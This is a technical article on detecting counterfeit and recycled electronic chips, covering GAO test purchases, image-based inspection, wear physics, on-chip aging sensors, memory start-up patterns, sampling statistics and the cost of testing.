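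A date after the last order does not always prove forgery. A factory may take some months to fill its final orders, and a licensed company may continue to make an old design. Neither explains a seven-year gap on a chip with the original maker's marking. The check also fails against a forger who looks up when the part was in production and picks a date from that period. Looking this up takes only a few minutes, so the check mostly catches careless forgers and those who give customers whatever date they ask for.

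The four parts with invented numbers were an even simpler test. The Senate committee gave GAO three false numbers, each made by changing the performance section of a real part number. One described a real voltage regulator with specifications that no version of it had. None was in the Defense Logistics Agency's catalogue, and the manufacturers GAO consulted had never made such parts. Forty vendors, all in China, offered to supply them anyway, and GAO bought from four. GAO then made up a number not based on any real part, and one vendor offered to supply that too.

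GAO acknowledges that the vendors may have ignored the false section of the number and sent the nearest real part. No laboratory examined these four parts, so nobody knows what they were. Even so, a vendor's offer to supply a part is not evidence that the part exists. Checking the catalogue before paying would have shown that all four part numbers were false.

### Why 12 out of 12 is not a detection rate

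GAO warns that its sample can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. It bought rare parts from the cheapest sellers, where fakes are most likely. Three vendors filled two orders each, and two supposedly separate vendors gave identical payment details, so the 12 purchases may have come from fewer than 12 independent forgers.

The same weakness limits what the sample shows about visual inspection. Even if the purchases had been a random selection of counterfeits, catching all 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because the purchases covered only four types of chip.

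The result is also somewhat circular, because SMT used these same tests to decide which parts were suspect. If one of the batches had been a flawless fake, SMT would have called it genuine, and nobody would have counted it as a miss. The manufacturers' records provide an independent check. They confirm false dates in seven of the 12 purchases, including the five for which GAO had requested false dates.

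The biggest gap in GAO's investigation is that it did not mix known genuine chips in with its purchases, so it gives no false-alarm rate for any of the tests. This matters most for visual inspection, because genuine chips that have spent ten years in a warehouse may also have scuffs, residues and dull pins. SMT knew that it was looking for counterfeits, and it sells both testing and obsolete parts, so it had some commercial interest in finding them. Bias could have affected how it judged the scratches, but is unlikely to explain the missing lead, the competitor's dies or the other company's name under the marking.

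A reference part would settle many such doubts. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes interpreting detailed images as subjective and error-prone without a trusted part or design file to compare them with. The University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection & Avoidance*, an overview of its research, lists low confidence in the results among the main problems of physical inspection. It adds that researchers don't fully understand which defects go with which type of counterfeit.

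### Inspecting photographs by computer

Researchers have tried for about a decade to automate visual inspection. A computer could examine every chip in a large shipment and apply the same standard throughout.

Early results from automated scratch detection were modest. In the Florida Institute for Cybersecurity's *Lecture 2 Counterfeit Electronics Optical Microscopy* (2021), a program that looks for scratches by detecting sudden changes in brightness found 14 of 22 scratches on four chips and marked three that were not there. On one of those chips it found only one of eight scratches. It correctly found none on an unscratched reference chip.

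Later systems learn from examples, so they need many photographs of real counterfeits, but such photographs are scarce. The University of Florida explains that academic researchers rarely have counterfeit samples, and the test laboratories that do have them lack the time and motivation to collect data. The university set up a public collection to fill this gap. According to Chakraborty and Forte, by 2018 it contained 433 photographs of 113 chips, which is very few for training a modern image-recognition system.

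The newest system avoids the shortage by using simulated fakes. In *FedEDAuth*, Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026) started with photographs of 6,387 chips, including processors, memory and logic chips from various manufacturers. They left 3,387 unchanged to represent genuine parts. They used software to add scratches, smudges, fingerprints, uneven texture or fading to the other 3,000, and labelled these counterfeit. They used 70% of the photographs for training, 15% for adjusting the system and 15% for the final test.

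The system classified 94.17% of the test photographs correctly. It detected 95.11% of the simulated counterfeits, and 93.25% of the photographs it flagged were simulated counterfeits. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 6 or 7%. If 10 chips in a shipment of 1,000 were fake and the system performed as well as it did in the test, it would flag nine or ten fakes and about 65 genuine chips.

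The system would probably work less well on real fakes. It learned to tell clean photographs from photographs with added damage, but a forger tries to make a worn chip look clean. Good blacktopping covers the scratches the system looks for, and a genuine chip with a fingerprint on it resembles some of the simulated fakes.

The photographs are also only 64 by 64 pixels. If a chip 20 millimetres wide fills the picture, each pixel covers about 0.3 millimetres. Lodge and colleagues found this resolution enough for the defects they had added, but sanding marks are much finer. SMT needed an electron microscope to confirm some of the resurfacing on parts GAO had bought.

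Lodge and colleagues do not report a test on manufacturers or chip types that were absent from the training photographs. Such a test would matter because buyers of obsolete parts constantly meet chips that the system has never seen. The case of the power amplifier suggests that if a maker changes its plastic, a system that has learned the old appearance may reject every new chip.

*FedEDAuth* is mainly meant to let companies train a shared system without showing one another their photographs. Each company trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting settings to a central server. In the experiment, the researchers divided their photographs among 50 simulated companies and had five of them sabotage the training by adding faint scratches to all their images, genuine and fake alike. In an earlier experiment from 2025, such sabotage had reduced accuracy from 94.47% to 93.01% with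 the most common way of combining the settings. The new method identified all five saboteurs and flagged none of the other 45 companies. When the saboteurs altered only half of their photographs, one of them became hard to tell from an honest company.

Shared training could eventually solve the data problem, since laboratories could contribute what they learn from real counterfeits without publishing the images. So far the method has been trained only on simulated counterfeits.

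Lodge and colleagues also describe *AutoDetect*, a 2024 system that learned only from detailed microscope photographs of genuine chips and flagged anything that looked different. Its accuracy was 83%, which can't be compared directly with *FedEDAuth*'s because the two systems used different photographs. The advantage of learning only from genuine chips is that nobody has to guess what the next counterfeit will look like.

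Other researchers have reached higher scores on easier problems. *TREX-F* (2025) describes a method that uses 3D X-ray scans to build a template for each of three popular circuit boards, including the Raspberry Pi 4. The method verified boards with an average accuracy of at least 95%. But a board has many more visible features than a chip, and the user must already have a template for that model.

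A system from Purdue University called RAPTOR checks a tag instead of the chip. The tag is a random pattern of gold nanoparticles that the manufacturer embeds in the package, and it is very difficult to copy. eeNews Europe's *AI powered optical detection to thwart counterfeit chips* reports that the team built a set of 10,000 images. RAPTOR detected 97.6% of simulated tampering in 2024. It cannot check chips already in warehouses and on old circuit boards, because they have no such tag.

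Researchers can collect real counterfeits. Carta and colleagues bought 318 counterfeit amplifiers on the open market for their electrical measurements, along with 233 genuine ones. There appear to be no published results for any image-based system from 2025 or 2026 on a comparable set of real counterfeit and genuine chips, with some manufacturers excluded from the training data.

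## Electrical tests and signs of wear in the silicon

A used chip is hard to expose with an ordinary electrical test because it still contains the right circuit. Laboratories mostly use two kinds of test, which Guin and colleagues call parametric and functional. A parametric test measures electrical quantities, such as how much current the chip draws and how quickly its outputs change. A functional test runs the chip and checks that its outputs are correct. A laboratory may add burn-in, which runs the chip under stress, usually heat, so that weak parts fail before anyone installs them.

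The simplest parametric test is a curve trace, which plots the current through a pin as the voltage on it varies. An empty package or the wrong die usually gives a visibly different curve from a reference part, and testers without a reference part can use the maker's data sheet instead. Functional tests reveal more, but they are among the most expensive methods for a complex chip. According to Tehranipoor, the automated test equipment also needs a description of the circuit, which an outside laboratory may not have.

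Laboratories do more testing when the risk is higher. Tehranipoor's 2018 summary of the AS6171 standard lists five levels of testing. The lowest includes only a curve trace at room temperature for active components such as chips. The middle level adds tests of the component's most important functions, also at room temperature. Only the top two levels cover the full temperature range, and only the highest includes burn-in, which lasts 240 hours for space-grade parts.

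A commercial chip with a military marking can therefore pass three of the five levels by working at room temperature. Guin and colleagues describe a part that worked in a cold chamber until the temperature fell to −35 °C, although it was rated for lower temperatures. But some commercial chips also work at military temperatures, and no electrical test can show that the maker never tested them at those temperatures.

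A used chip can pass electrical tests at every level. A data sheet gives the limits a part must meet, and makers leave some room within them for wear and for differences between chips, so a chip that has become 2% slower will usually still meet those limits.

Comparing a suspect chip with new chips, instead of with the data sheet, can reveal smaller changes. In one experiment that Guin and colleagues describe, researchers made 49 measurements, including highest working speed and lowest working voltage, on each of 313 processors from several production lots. They repeated the measurements at four points during burn-in. A program condensed the results into nine values per chip and used half of the new chips to set the normal range. It classified any chip outside that range as used, and was correct for every chip.

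Few buyers could get that many new chips for comparison. In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) cite a success rate of only 19.2% for the best nondestructive parametric method on used microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip. A coin toss would sort new chips from used ones more accurately, so the figure probably measures something narrower, such as the share of used chips identified. Williams and colleagues attribute the low rate to natural differences between new chips, which can be larger than the effect of wear.

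### How use slows a chip

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal reaches a level called the threshold voltage. This threshold rises with use in two main ways. In some transistors, heat and the electric field create defects that trap charge next to the silicon while the transistor is on. In others, fast-moving electrons get stuck near one end of the transistor each time it switches.

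The rise in the threshold roughly follows a power law:

shift = A × tⁿ

Here t is the time in use, and A depends on temperature, voltage and workload. The exponent n is well below 1, so a chip wears quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If n is 1/6, half of the ten-year shift occurs in the first 57 days, or 1/64 of the ten years, because (1/64)^(1/6) = 1/2.

Two months of use cause half as much shift as ten years, which helps a tester who only wants to know whether a chip is new. This rapid early change also makes dating a chip much harder, because the shift after two years is already 76% of its ten-year value.

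The exponent varies with the technology and conditions. In a simulation reported by Guin and colleagues, a circuit path slowed by about 10% in one year and 17% in four, which implies an exponent of nearly 0.4.

A higher threshold slows the circuit because the transistors conduct less strongly at the same supply voltage. In *System-Level Counterfeit Detection Using On-Chip Ring Oscillator Array*, Wang, Han and Tehranipoor (2019) give the delay as proportional to 1/(V − Vt)^α if nothing else changes, where V is the supply voltage, Vt is the threshold and α is a constant of the manufacturing process. For example, if V is 1.0 V, Vt is 0.30 V and α is 1.3, a 10-millivolt rise in the threshold from use multiplies the delay by (0.70/0.69)^1.3, an increase of about 1.9%.

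New chips can easily differ by more than that. Wang and colleagues cite threshold variations of up to 30% in modern processes. In this example, 30% is 90 mV, nine times the shift from wear. A new chip whose thresholds were all 90 mV higher would be about 20% slower. Whole chips usually differ less, because a circuit averages over many transistors and makers reject the slowest parts. Still, a tester can't tell from one chip's speed alone whether it has slowed with wear or was that slow when new.

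Wear also fades. Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues studied this in *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*. They used ring oscillators, which are loops of simple circuits whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1 at a frequency that shows how fast the transistors are. They ran oscillators designed for 0.9 V at up to 2.4 V for a total of 3,000 seconds, which slowed the worst-affected one by about 40%.

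After 36 hours at room temperature, 81 to 89% of the slowing remained in the most heavily stressed oscillators. After 12 hours at 200 °C, 22 to 25% remained, and a further 72 hours at 300 °C reduced it to between 3 and 10%. A forger could therefore use heat to remove much of the evidence that a chip had been used, although a plastic package would probably not look new after the 300 °C treatment. Recyclers already heat boards to loosen the chips, but only for minutes, and it is unclear how much of the slowing this reverses.

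The table summarizes the methods that try to detect wear or an unfamiliar circuit despite these difficulties.

| Method | Sign of a used or false chip | What the tester needs for comparison | Must the maker add a circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many parametric measurements | Values outside the range of new chips | Many new chips of the same type | No |
| Built-in aging sensor | A gap between two oscillators | A limit set by the maker | Yes |
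| Oscillators loaded by the tester | Neighboring areas run at different speeds | Little or nothing | No, but the chip must be programmable |
| Start-up pattern of memory | Too many cells start as 1 | Typical values for new chips | No |
| Timing of flash memory | Slow erasing | New chips of the same model | No |
| Power or radio signature | A pattern unlike that of a genuine chip | Genuine chips or stored signatures | Usually not |

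### Sensors built into the chip

A maker can build a wear sensor from two matching ring oscillators placed side by side. One is under stress whenever the chip is in use, while the other stays off except during measurements. Because they are close together, they share most manufacturing variations, so a growing gap between their frequencies indicates use.

*Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs* (Shakya, Guin and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that classifies a chip as recycled if the unstressed oscillator's frequency exceeds the stressed one's by more than a set limit. The two frequencies differ slightly even in a new chip, so any limit produces some errors.

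Suppose the differences in new chips follow a bell curve, and use shifts the whole curve up by three standard deviations. A limit halfway between the two averages wrongly flags 6.7% of new chips as used and misses 6.7% of used chips. If the maker raises the limit until it flags only 1% of new chips, the sensor misses about 25% of used ones.

The maker would normally have to wear out some chips on purpose to find the best limit. Shakya and colleagues propose setting it from new chips alone and giving each chip several pairs of oscillators. The maker measures every pair, chooses the one whose difference is closest to the limit without exceeding it, and blows fuses to make that choice permanent. It discards a chip if every pair's difference exceeds the limit.

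Putting several pairs on each chip allows a stricter limit without much waste. If each pair has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit, a maker using one pair per chip would discard half its output, but one using seven independent pairs would discard less than 1%. Shakya and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. They report that an early sensor of this type could detect recycling only after at least a month of use, while a later one needed three days.

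Baking the chip could defeat such a sensor. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues therefore suggest adding oscillators that the maker deliberately wears out at the factory. Heat that makes the ordinary oscillators look new will also speed up the worn ones, which reveals the baking. Their measurements support the principle, but they tested oscillators rather than a finished sensor, so they have no detection rate.

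*Self-contained LDO Odometer to Detect Recycled Counterfeit AMS Chips* (Roy, Chen and Forte, 2023) extends built-in sensors to analog and mixed-signal chips, using a voltage regulator to record wear. This could be useful because analog chips are among the most often counterfeited.

Buyers can use any of these sensors without a reference part, but nobody can add a sensor to a finished chip. In 2020, Williams and colleagues knew of no product that contained one. Even if chipmakers adopted the sensors now, the obsolete parts that brokers sell would still have none.

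### Oscillators loaded into programmable chips

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the type of chip that came loose in the P-8A's ice detector, don't have this problem. The buyer configures an FPGA's circuit, so a tester can load oscillators into it, measure them and then erase them.

Most early methods used new FPGAs to establish normal oscillator speeds. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (Isaka, Shintani and colleagues, 2022) instead compares different parts of the same chip. Manufacturing differences mostly change gradually across a die, so neighboring oscillators should run at similar speeds. If an earlier owner's circuit occupied only one of two adjacent areas, wear creates a sudden difference in speed between them.

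One study measured 42,112 oscillators on a chip and compared each column of oscillators with the one beside it. A program then calculated an anomaly score from how unlikely the difference was. A high score meant that the chip had probably been used.

The method was tested on 35 new Xilinx Artix-7 chips from different distributors. Nine of them were then aged by running a test circuit or a small processor for one to six hours at 135 °C, estimated to equal 3 to 18 days of normal use, and left to rest for about five days. New chips scored about 1 to 10, while some scores for the chips aged for six hours were above 20. The method flagged eight of the nine aged chips and none of the 35 new ones.

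The result is good for such short use, but it probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Isaka and colleagues report performance at the best limit, which they could choose only because they knew which chips had been used. The missed chip had run for one hour, and another one-hour chip scored almost the same as a new one. They acknowledge that detecting the missed chip in practice might require some new chips to set the limit. The sample is also so small that the true detection rate could be 57%, or the false-alarm rate 8%.

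The method may also be weaker if the earlier circuit filled the whole chip and stressed every column equally, because the comparison would then cancel out much of the evidence. Isaka and colleagues expect the method to work for large circuits because the processor left marks over a wider area than the smaller test circuit did, but neither circuit filled the chip.

Their experiment also shows how much a rest period matters. An earlier method, which sorts oscillator frequencies into clusters, had worked well on chips tested without a rest. When Isaka and colleagues applied it to all the oscillators on their rested chips, it caught none of the nine. *Unsupervised Recycled FPGA Detection Using Symmetry Analysis* (2023) describes a later version of the neighbor method that needs fewer comparisons.

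Other digital chips can't accept new oscillators, but a tester can time the signal paths they already have. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, three months of use was enough to distinguish every used chip from the new ones. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) compares fast-aging paths with slow-aging ones in the same chip, so the tester doesn't need a reference chip. The tester still needs a timing model of the design, and few outside buyers could get one for a commercial chip.

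### Start-up patterns in memory

Many chips contain SRAM, memory that holds data only while the power is on. Each cell has two opposing halves. When the power comes on, the half with the lower threshold voltage usually switches first, which determines whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. In a new chip, random manufacturing differences determine which half has the lower threshold, so about 50% of the cells start as 1.

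Use upsets this balance because a cell that holds a 0 for a long time wears on one side and becomes more likely to start as a 1. Programs tend to store more zeros than ones. In five typical programs for small devices, Williams and colleagues found that the average bit was a 1 only 22.7% of the time. A used chip therefore gradually develops a surplus of cells that start as 1.

One test for used chips is to switch a chip on 51 times at 20 °C and count the memory cells that always start as 1 and those that always start as 0. If the first count minus the second is too far above the normal value for new chips, the chip is classed as used. A more detailed version allows for patterns that come from the chip's design, and another also uses knowledge of the program the chip probably ran.

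Williams and colleagues measured 18 new microcontrollers from Texas Instruments and aged five others, each with a different program, for 156 hours at high voltage and 80 °C, which they estimate equals five years of use. They used these measurements to simulate 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips. The version of their test that accounted for the chip's design classified 84.1% of the simulated chips correctly. It caught about 85% of the used chips and wrongly flagged about 17% of the new ones. Knowing the program raised the accuracy to 92.0% and cut false alarms to about 8%.

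In a shipment of 1,000 chips, 100 of them used, the version without knowledge of the program would flag about 85 of the used chips and 153 of the new ones. It could help a laboratory choose which chips to examine more closely, but its result alone would be weak grounds for a buyer to reject parts.

Accuracy was lower for lightly used chips, at 72.9% after the equivalent of 4.6 months. It also depended heavily on the data stored in the memory. A program that filled the memory with English text left a weaker imbalance, and accuracy fell to between 64 and 70%. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) describes the same problem in separate memory chips, where the number of ones changed unpredictably after aging with random data.

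Six weeks without power reduced the accuracy of the microcontroller test by about 7%. A forger could try to reverse the wear by storing the opposite data under stress, but Williams and colleagues estimate that reversing five years of wear would take special equipment and seven days per chip, which is more effort than most forgers would put into a cheap part.

A test can be much more precise if the maker recorded the chip's start-up pattern before selling it. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2017) heat a new chip to find the cells that reliably start with opposite values at room temperature and when hot. These cells are also the most sensitive to wear. The tester later counts how many have changed since the original reading and classifies the chip as used if the count exceeds a limit.

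In the researchers' experiment, fewer than 1,000 such cells were enough to reduce both error rates to 0.1% or less. They calculated these rates from a statistical model of three microcontroller boards rather than by counting errors in thousands of chips. Makers would also have to keep a record for every part they sell, so the method doesn't help with chips already on the market.

Some researchers have tried to detect earlier use without factory records or reference chips by deliberately aging the suspect chip. Lodge and colleagues' method wears the chip for a short time and estimates its earlier use from the resulting memory errors. This could work because wear slows as a chip is used. Under the power law with an exponent of 1/6, a new chip's threshold rises about 800 times as much in its first day of use as a year-old chip's does in one more day. The real difference would be smaller, because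 some of a used chip's wear fades while it is idle and returns quickly when it is used again.

### Timing flash memory

Flash memory stores data as charge behind a thin insulating layer. Each erase and rewrite slightly damages this layer, which typically makes the memory slower to erase and faster to program. A tester can time both operations on a suspect chip and compare the results with those for new chips of the same model. A much longer erase time suggests heavy use.

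The maker doesn't have to add anything to the chip, but the tester needs a reference, since normal times differ between models and production batches. The method suits memory from phones and storage drives, which is rewritten often, but it is almost useless for a microcontroller whose owner loaded one program and never changed it. The laboratory should time the memory before any long X-ray scan, because the scan could change the result.

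### Power and radio signatures

A working chip draws current and gives off weak radio waves in patterns that depend on its circuit and its task. A tester can record either signal while the suspect chip and genuine ones run the same task, then use a program to check whether the suspect's signal matches. This method detects clones and some remarked chips better than recycled ones, because a different circuit usually changes the signal more than wear does.

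*WIP* (2025), a paper about teaching with fake chips, cites EMFORCED, a method that identifies remarked and cloned chips by applying machine learning to electromagnetic signals. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) describes researchers who determined the speed of oscillators inside an FPGA from the oscillators' radiation, without a wired measurement.

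Wang and colleagues use a signature to check a chip and its circuit board together. They put an array of oscillators in the chip and record the frequencies twice, the second time at a clock speed that makes the board resonate, so the second reading also depends on the board's exact dimensions. In tests on FPGA systems, the method identified every counterfeit and determined whether the chip, the board or both were counterfeit with 97.62% confidence. The seller has to build in the array and keep a record of each signature, but the buyer can run the check remotely.

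The electrical signatures of genuine but aged parts overlap with those of counterfeit or reworked ones, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (January 2026).

### Laboratory wear and real use

Most of the detection rates above come from chips that researchers wore out themselves or simulated. Researchers use heat and high voltage to speed up wear, then estimate the equivalent time in normal use. That estimate depends strongly on the formula. Williams and colleagues raise the voltage ratio to the 14th power. With an exponent of 12, their estimate of five years would fall to less than two and a half.

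Gao and colleagues kept their boards at 80 °C for 48 hours, which they equate to 22 days of use. However, the formula and constants they print give only about three days, and the formula Isaka and colleagues use for FPGAs would give about 41 days. Claims such as "detects three weeks of use" therefore cannot be compared between experiments, even when the detection rates can.

The best evidence from real use comes from Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*. They read the start-up memory of 154 microcontroller boards that researchers had used for 2 to 18 months in a shared French test facility. They switched on each board 1,000 times, trained several programs on 107 boards and tested them on the other 47.

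The best program estimated the time in use with an average error of about 24%. The best F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.94 for sorting boards as above or below nine months of use and about 0.65 for sorting them into six-month steps. These results show that ordinary use leaves a measurable trace, but the experiment did not test whether the programs could tell recycled chips from new ones, because none of the 154 boards was new.

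The trace was also fainter than some laboratory work had suggested. Lanzieri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the share of ones rose by up to 4% after about a week, but saw much smaller changes themselves. They suggest that differences in how the memories were made could explain this. Changes in the programs being run may also have blurred the pattern. On seven other microcontrollers, which had run the same program for two years at a particle accelerator, the boundary between used and unused memory was easy to see.

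A recycled chip from the market has also been through rough removal, cleaning and storage. None of the wear experiments described here used chips that police had seized or researchers had bought from suspicious sellers. Carta and colleagues did buy counterfeit amplifiers, but most of the types they opened were imitations with a different circuit, so measurements on those parts mostly show whether a tester can recognize a copy.

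One reason for the lack of market tests is that it is hard to confirm whether a chip bought on the market is recycled. Opening the package can reveal a wrong die, but a recycled chip has the right one. Researchers could instead buy scrap boards with a known history, remove the chips as recyclers do, and mix them with new chips of the same model. They could then measure how often a test misses recycled chips and how often it wrongly flags new ones, under much more realistic conditions.

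### Graphics processors and AI accelerators

No public experiment appears to have shown that any of these methods can tell a used graphics processor or AI accelerator from a new one. The closest is probably the test of 313 production processors, but Guin and colleagues do not describe those as graphics or AI chips.

The methods that work on small chips are hard to apply to graphics processors. These processors contain plenty of SRAM, but a tester has to read it before the start-up software overwrites it. Lanzieri and colleagues could do this because they controlled the first code that ran on their boards, but the owner of a graphics card normally doesn't have that control. The owner also can't load oscillators into a processor with a fixed circuit. Measuring the processor's speed from outside is not precise enough, because modern processors keep adjusting their clock and voltage as they warm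 up, which can easily hide a 2% slowdown.

The manufacturer is in a much better position to detect wear because it can measure each processor before selling it. It could record the lowest voltage at which the chip runs correctly at a fixed speed and temperature, then repeat the measurement if a buyer later had doubts. Because each chip would be compared with its own record, differences between new chips would not affect the result, and even a shift of 10 mV might be visible. The manufacturer would still have to allow for recovery and measurement error, and make sure that the serial number led to the right record.

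## How many parts to test, at what cost, and how far laboratories agree

Laboratories rarely use every method on every chip in a shipment. Even an error-free test can therefore pass a shipment that contains fakes, if none of them is in the sample.

### The chance of missing every fake

Suppose a share p of the chips in a large shipment is fake. A chip picked at random is then genuine with probability 1 − p. Taking one chip out of a large shipment hardly changes the mix, so the chance that all n chips in a sample are genuine is

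(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the parts in a shipment are fake and 45 are sampled, the chance that the shipment passes a perfect test is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. If the test detects only 80% of the fakes in the sample, p in the formula drops from 5% to 4%, and the chance of a pass rises to 16%.

The table gives the chance that a perfect test finds nothing wrong.

| Share of fakes | 3 chips tested | 45 tested | 116 tested | 230 tested |
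|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 2% | 94% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 86% | 10% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 51% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A tester is slightly more likely to catch a fake in a small shipment, because each genuine chip removed raises the share of fakes among the rest. *On The Limits of Test in Assuring the Integrity of Products* (Cohen and Lee, 2014) gives 168 parts as the typical lot the Defense Logistics Agency buys. If eight of the 168 are fake and a laboratory tests 45, it misses all eight about 8% of the time, whereas the formula gives 11%.

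Cohen and Lee, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, point out that chip makers typically deliver about 100 bad parts per million. To show with 90% confidence that another source is as good, a buyer would have to test about 23,000 parts without a failure. They conclude that even testing every part in a small lot can't establish a rate of 1%. (Their chart gives 299 parts for that rate, but that is the sample for 95% confidence. At 90% it takes 230.) This is right about the seller's goods in general, but a buyer who runs a perfect, harmless test on all 168 chips knows how many of them are fake. The limit matters when the buyer wants to use those results to skip testing the next lot.

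### Salted lots and destructive tests

Ordinary quality control treats chips with the same date and lot code as coming from a single production run. If they do, opening three chips reveals nearly as much as opening a hundred, because all are genuine or all are fake. A seller can exploit this assumption by mixing fakes into a mostly genuine lot. Cohen and Lee call this salting and report that buyers have already encountered it.

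Salting a genuine lot with a few counterfeits makes them harder to catch, but the seller gives up most of the profit. In the earlier example, a genuine chip costs $10 and a counterfeit $3. A seller who delivers 1,000 counterfeits saves $7,000, but any competent test of a few chips will expose them. With 5% fakes, the seller saves only $350, and the lot has an 86% chance of passing a three-chip test that never misses a fake. With 20% fakes, the seller saves $1,400, and the lot still passes about half the time.

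Destructive tests are the easiest to beat this way because they use up the stock. If a laboratory opened 116 chips from a lot of 168, the buyer would have 52 left. The sampling plan that Tehranipoor described in 2018 therefore puts only three of its 119 chips through the solvent tests and then decapsulation. The other 116 are for detailed visual inspection, a number meant to give 90% confidence that no more than 2% of the lot is bad.

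A laboratory can learn more from those three chips if it first looks at or X-rays the whole lot, then opens one chip from each group that seems different instead of choosing at random. This helps only if the fakes differ visibly from the rest.

The formula also fails if the seller controls the sample, as with the C-27J's memory chips and the spliced reels. A larger sample chosen the same way would not have helped in either case.

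Under AS6171, the laboratory stops testing if any chip in the sample shows signs of being counterfeit, according to PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit laboratories. The customer then decides whether to resume with a larger sample or with every chip.

Under such a strict rule, even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. If a test wrongly flags 1% of genuine chips, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one chip in 69% of entirely genuine samples of 116. In practice the errors probably cluster, since chips from one lot look alike, but the laboratory still has to follow up each suspicious sign before it condemns a lot. According to PJLabs, one conclusive sign, such as a missing die, may be enough, while several weaker ones may not be.

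### Rare fakes and false alarms

When fakes are rare, even a good test flags mostly genuine chips. If 1% of 10,000 chips are fake, a test that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine chips will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine chips, so only about 16% of the flagged chips are fake.

The false-alarm rate would have to be below 1% for at least half of the flagged chips to be fake. Raising the detection rate alone would help little, because even if the test caught all 100 fakes, only 17% of the flagged chips would be fake.

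A second test on the flagged chips helps a lot if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the 95 fakes and 25 of the 495 genuine chips, so 78% of the chips that failed both tests would be fake. But two tests can easily go wrong for the same reason, as visual inspection and X-rays could on the power amplifier that Carta and colleagues studied.

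Cohen and Lee report that at least 1.3% of the Defense Logistics Agency's purchases contained counterfeits, and by some measures up to 8.6%. These rates are among the highest in the defense supply chain because the agency buys mostly obsolete parts. For parts bought from the manufacturer or an authorized distributor, they suggest a rate far below 0.01%, based on judgment rather than a count.

### What testing costs and when it pays

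Cohen and Lee collected rough estimates from defense contractors and test laboratories, which put a simple check of incoming parts at about $2,000 per lot and outsourced testing under the distributors' standard AS6081 at about $7,500. NTS, a company that sells such tests, lists prices of $800 to $2,000 for a lot of fewer than 200 parts on its undated page *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*. The higher price is for lots that need destructive analysis.

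For a lot of 168 parts, a $2,000 test costs about $12 a part and a $7,500 test about $45. For a lot of ten, the cheaper test would cost $200 a part. Many chips are worth much less than that, so a buyer would pay for the test only to protect the equipment the chips go into.

These prices also limit how closely laboratories can inspect each part. Tehranipoor puts the test time at several hours per part. At three hours each, 116 parts would take one inspector almost nine working weeks. At a guessed rate of $100 an hour, $2,000 buys 20 hours of laboratory time, or about ten minutes for each of 119 chips. Laboratories must therefore inspect most of the sample fairly quickly and use the slow methods on only a few chips.

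To find out when testing is worth the money, Cohen and Lee compare the expected cost per lot with and without it. They assume that an undetected counterfeit lot costs $2.7 million, as the THAAD chips did, and that dealing with each suspect lot costs $1,000. They set the share of counterfeits missed at 18% and the false-alarm rate at 28%, based on a trial with 11 laboratories.

| Expected cost per lot | 1.3% of lots counterfeit | 0.01% of lots counterfeit |
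|---|---|---|
| Without testing | $35,100 | $270 |
| With testing: the test | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| With testing: missed counterfeits | $6,318 | $49 |
| With testing: suspect lots | $287 | $280 |
| **With testing: total** | **$8,605** | **$2,329** |

Testing cuts the expected cost by three-quarters for the riskier purchases and multiplies it by more than eight for the safer ones. Under the same assumptions, a $2,000 test breaks even when about one lot in 1,000 is counterfeit, and a $7,500 test breaks even when one in 285 is.

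The result depends heavily on the $2.7 million, the cost of one unusually expensive repair. If a missed lot costs $50,000, the $2,000 test pays only when more than about one lot in 18 is counterfeit. The $1,000 for a suspect lot looks too low. Foster (2022), of the Defense Logistics Agency, warned in a symposium abstract that a false alarm can add months or years to the search for a discontinued part. If a false alarm cost $50,000, a 28% false-alarm rate would add about $14,000 to the cost of testing each lot. Testing would still pay if 1.3% of lots were counterfeit, but by a much smaller margin.

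Cohen and Lee conclude that testing is unlikely to be an effective substitute for a trustworthy supplier. That seems right when the buyer can choose such a supplier, but for many obsolete parts the buyer cannot.

### Counterfeit defect coverage

Guin, DiMase and Tehranipoor proposed a measure called counterfeit defect coverage to help buyers with limited budgets decide which tests to pay for. AS6171 uses a version of it, and DiMase is a former chair of the committee that writes that standard.

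The measure starts from a list of defects, such as ghost markings, broken wires or the wrong die. For each combination of test and defect, experts estimate the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the test will reveal the defect. They also estimate how often each defect occurs in counterfeits. If several tests look for the same defect with confidences x₁, x₂ and so on, the combined confidence is

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…

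Coverage is the average of these combined confidences, with more weight for the more common defects.

Suppose one test finds sanding marks with a confidence of 0.7 and another with 0.6. Their combined confidence is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the two tests together find a wrong die with a confidence of 0.4, and sanding marks are three times as common, coverage is (3 × 0.88 + 0.4)/4, or 76%.

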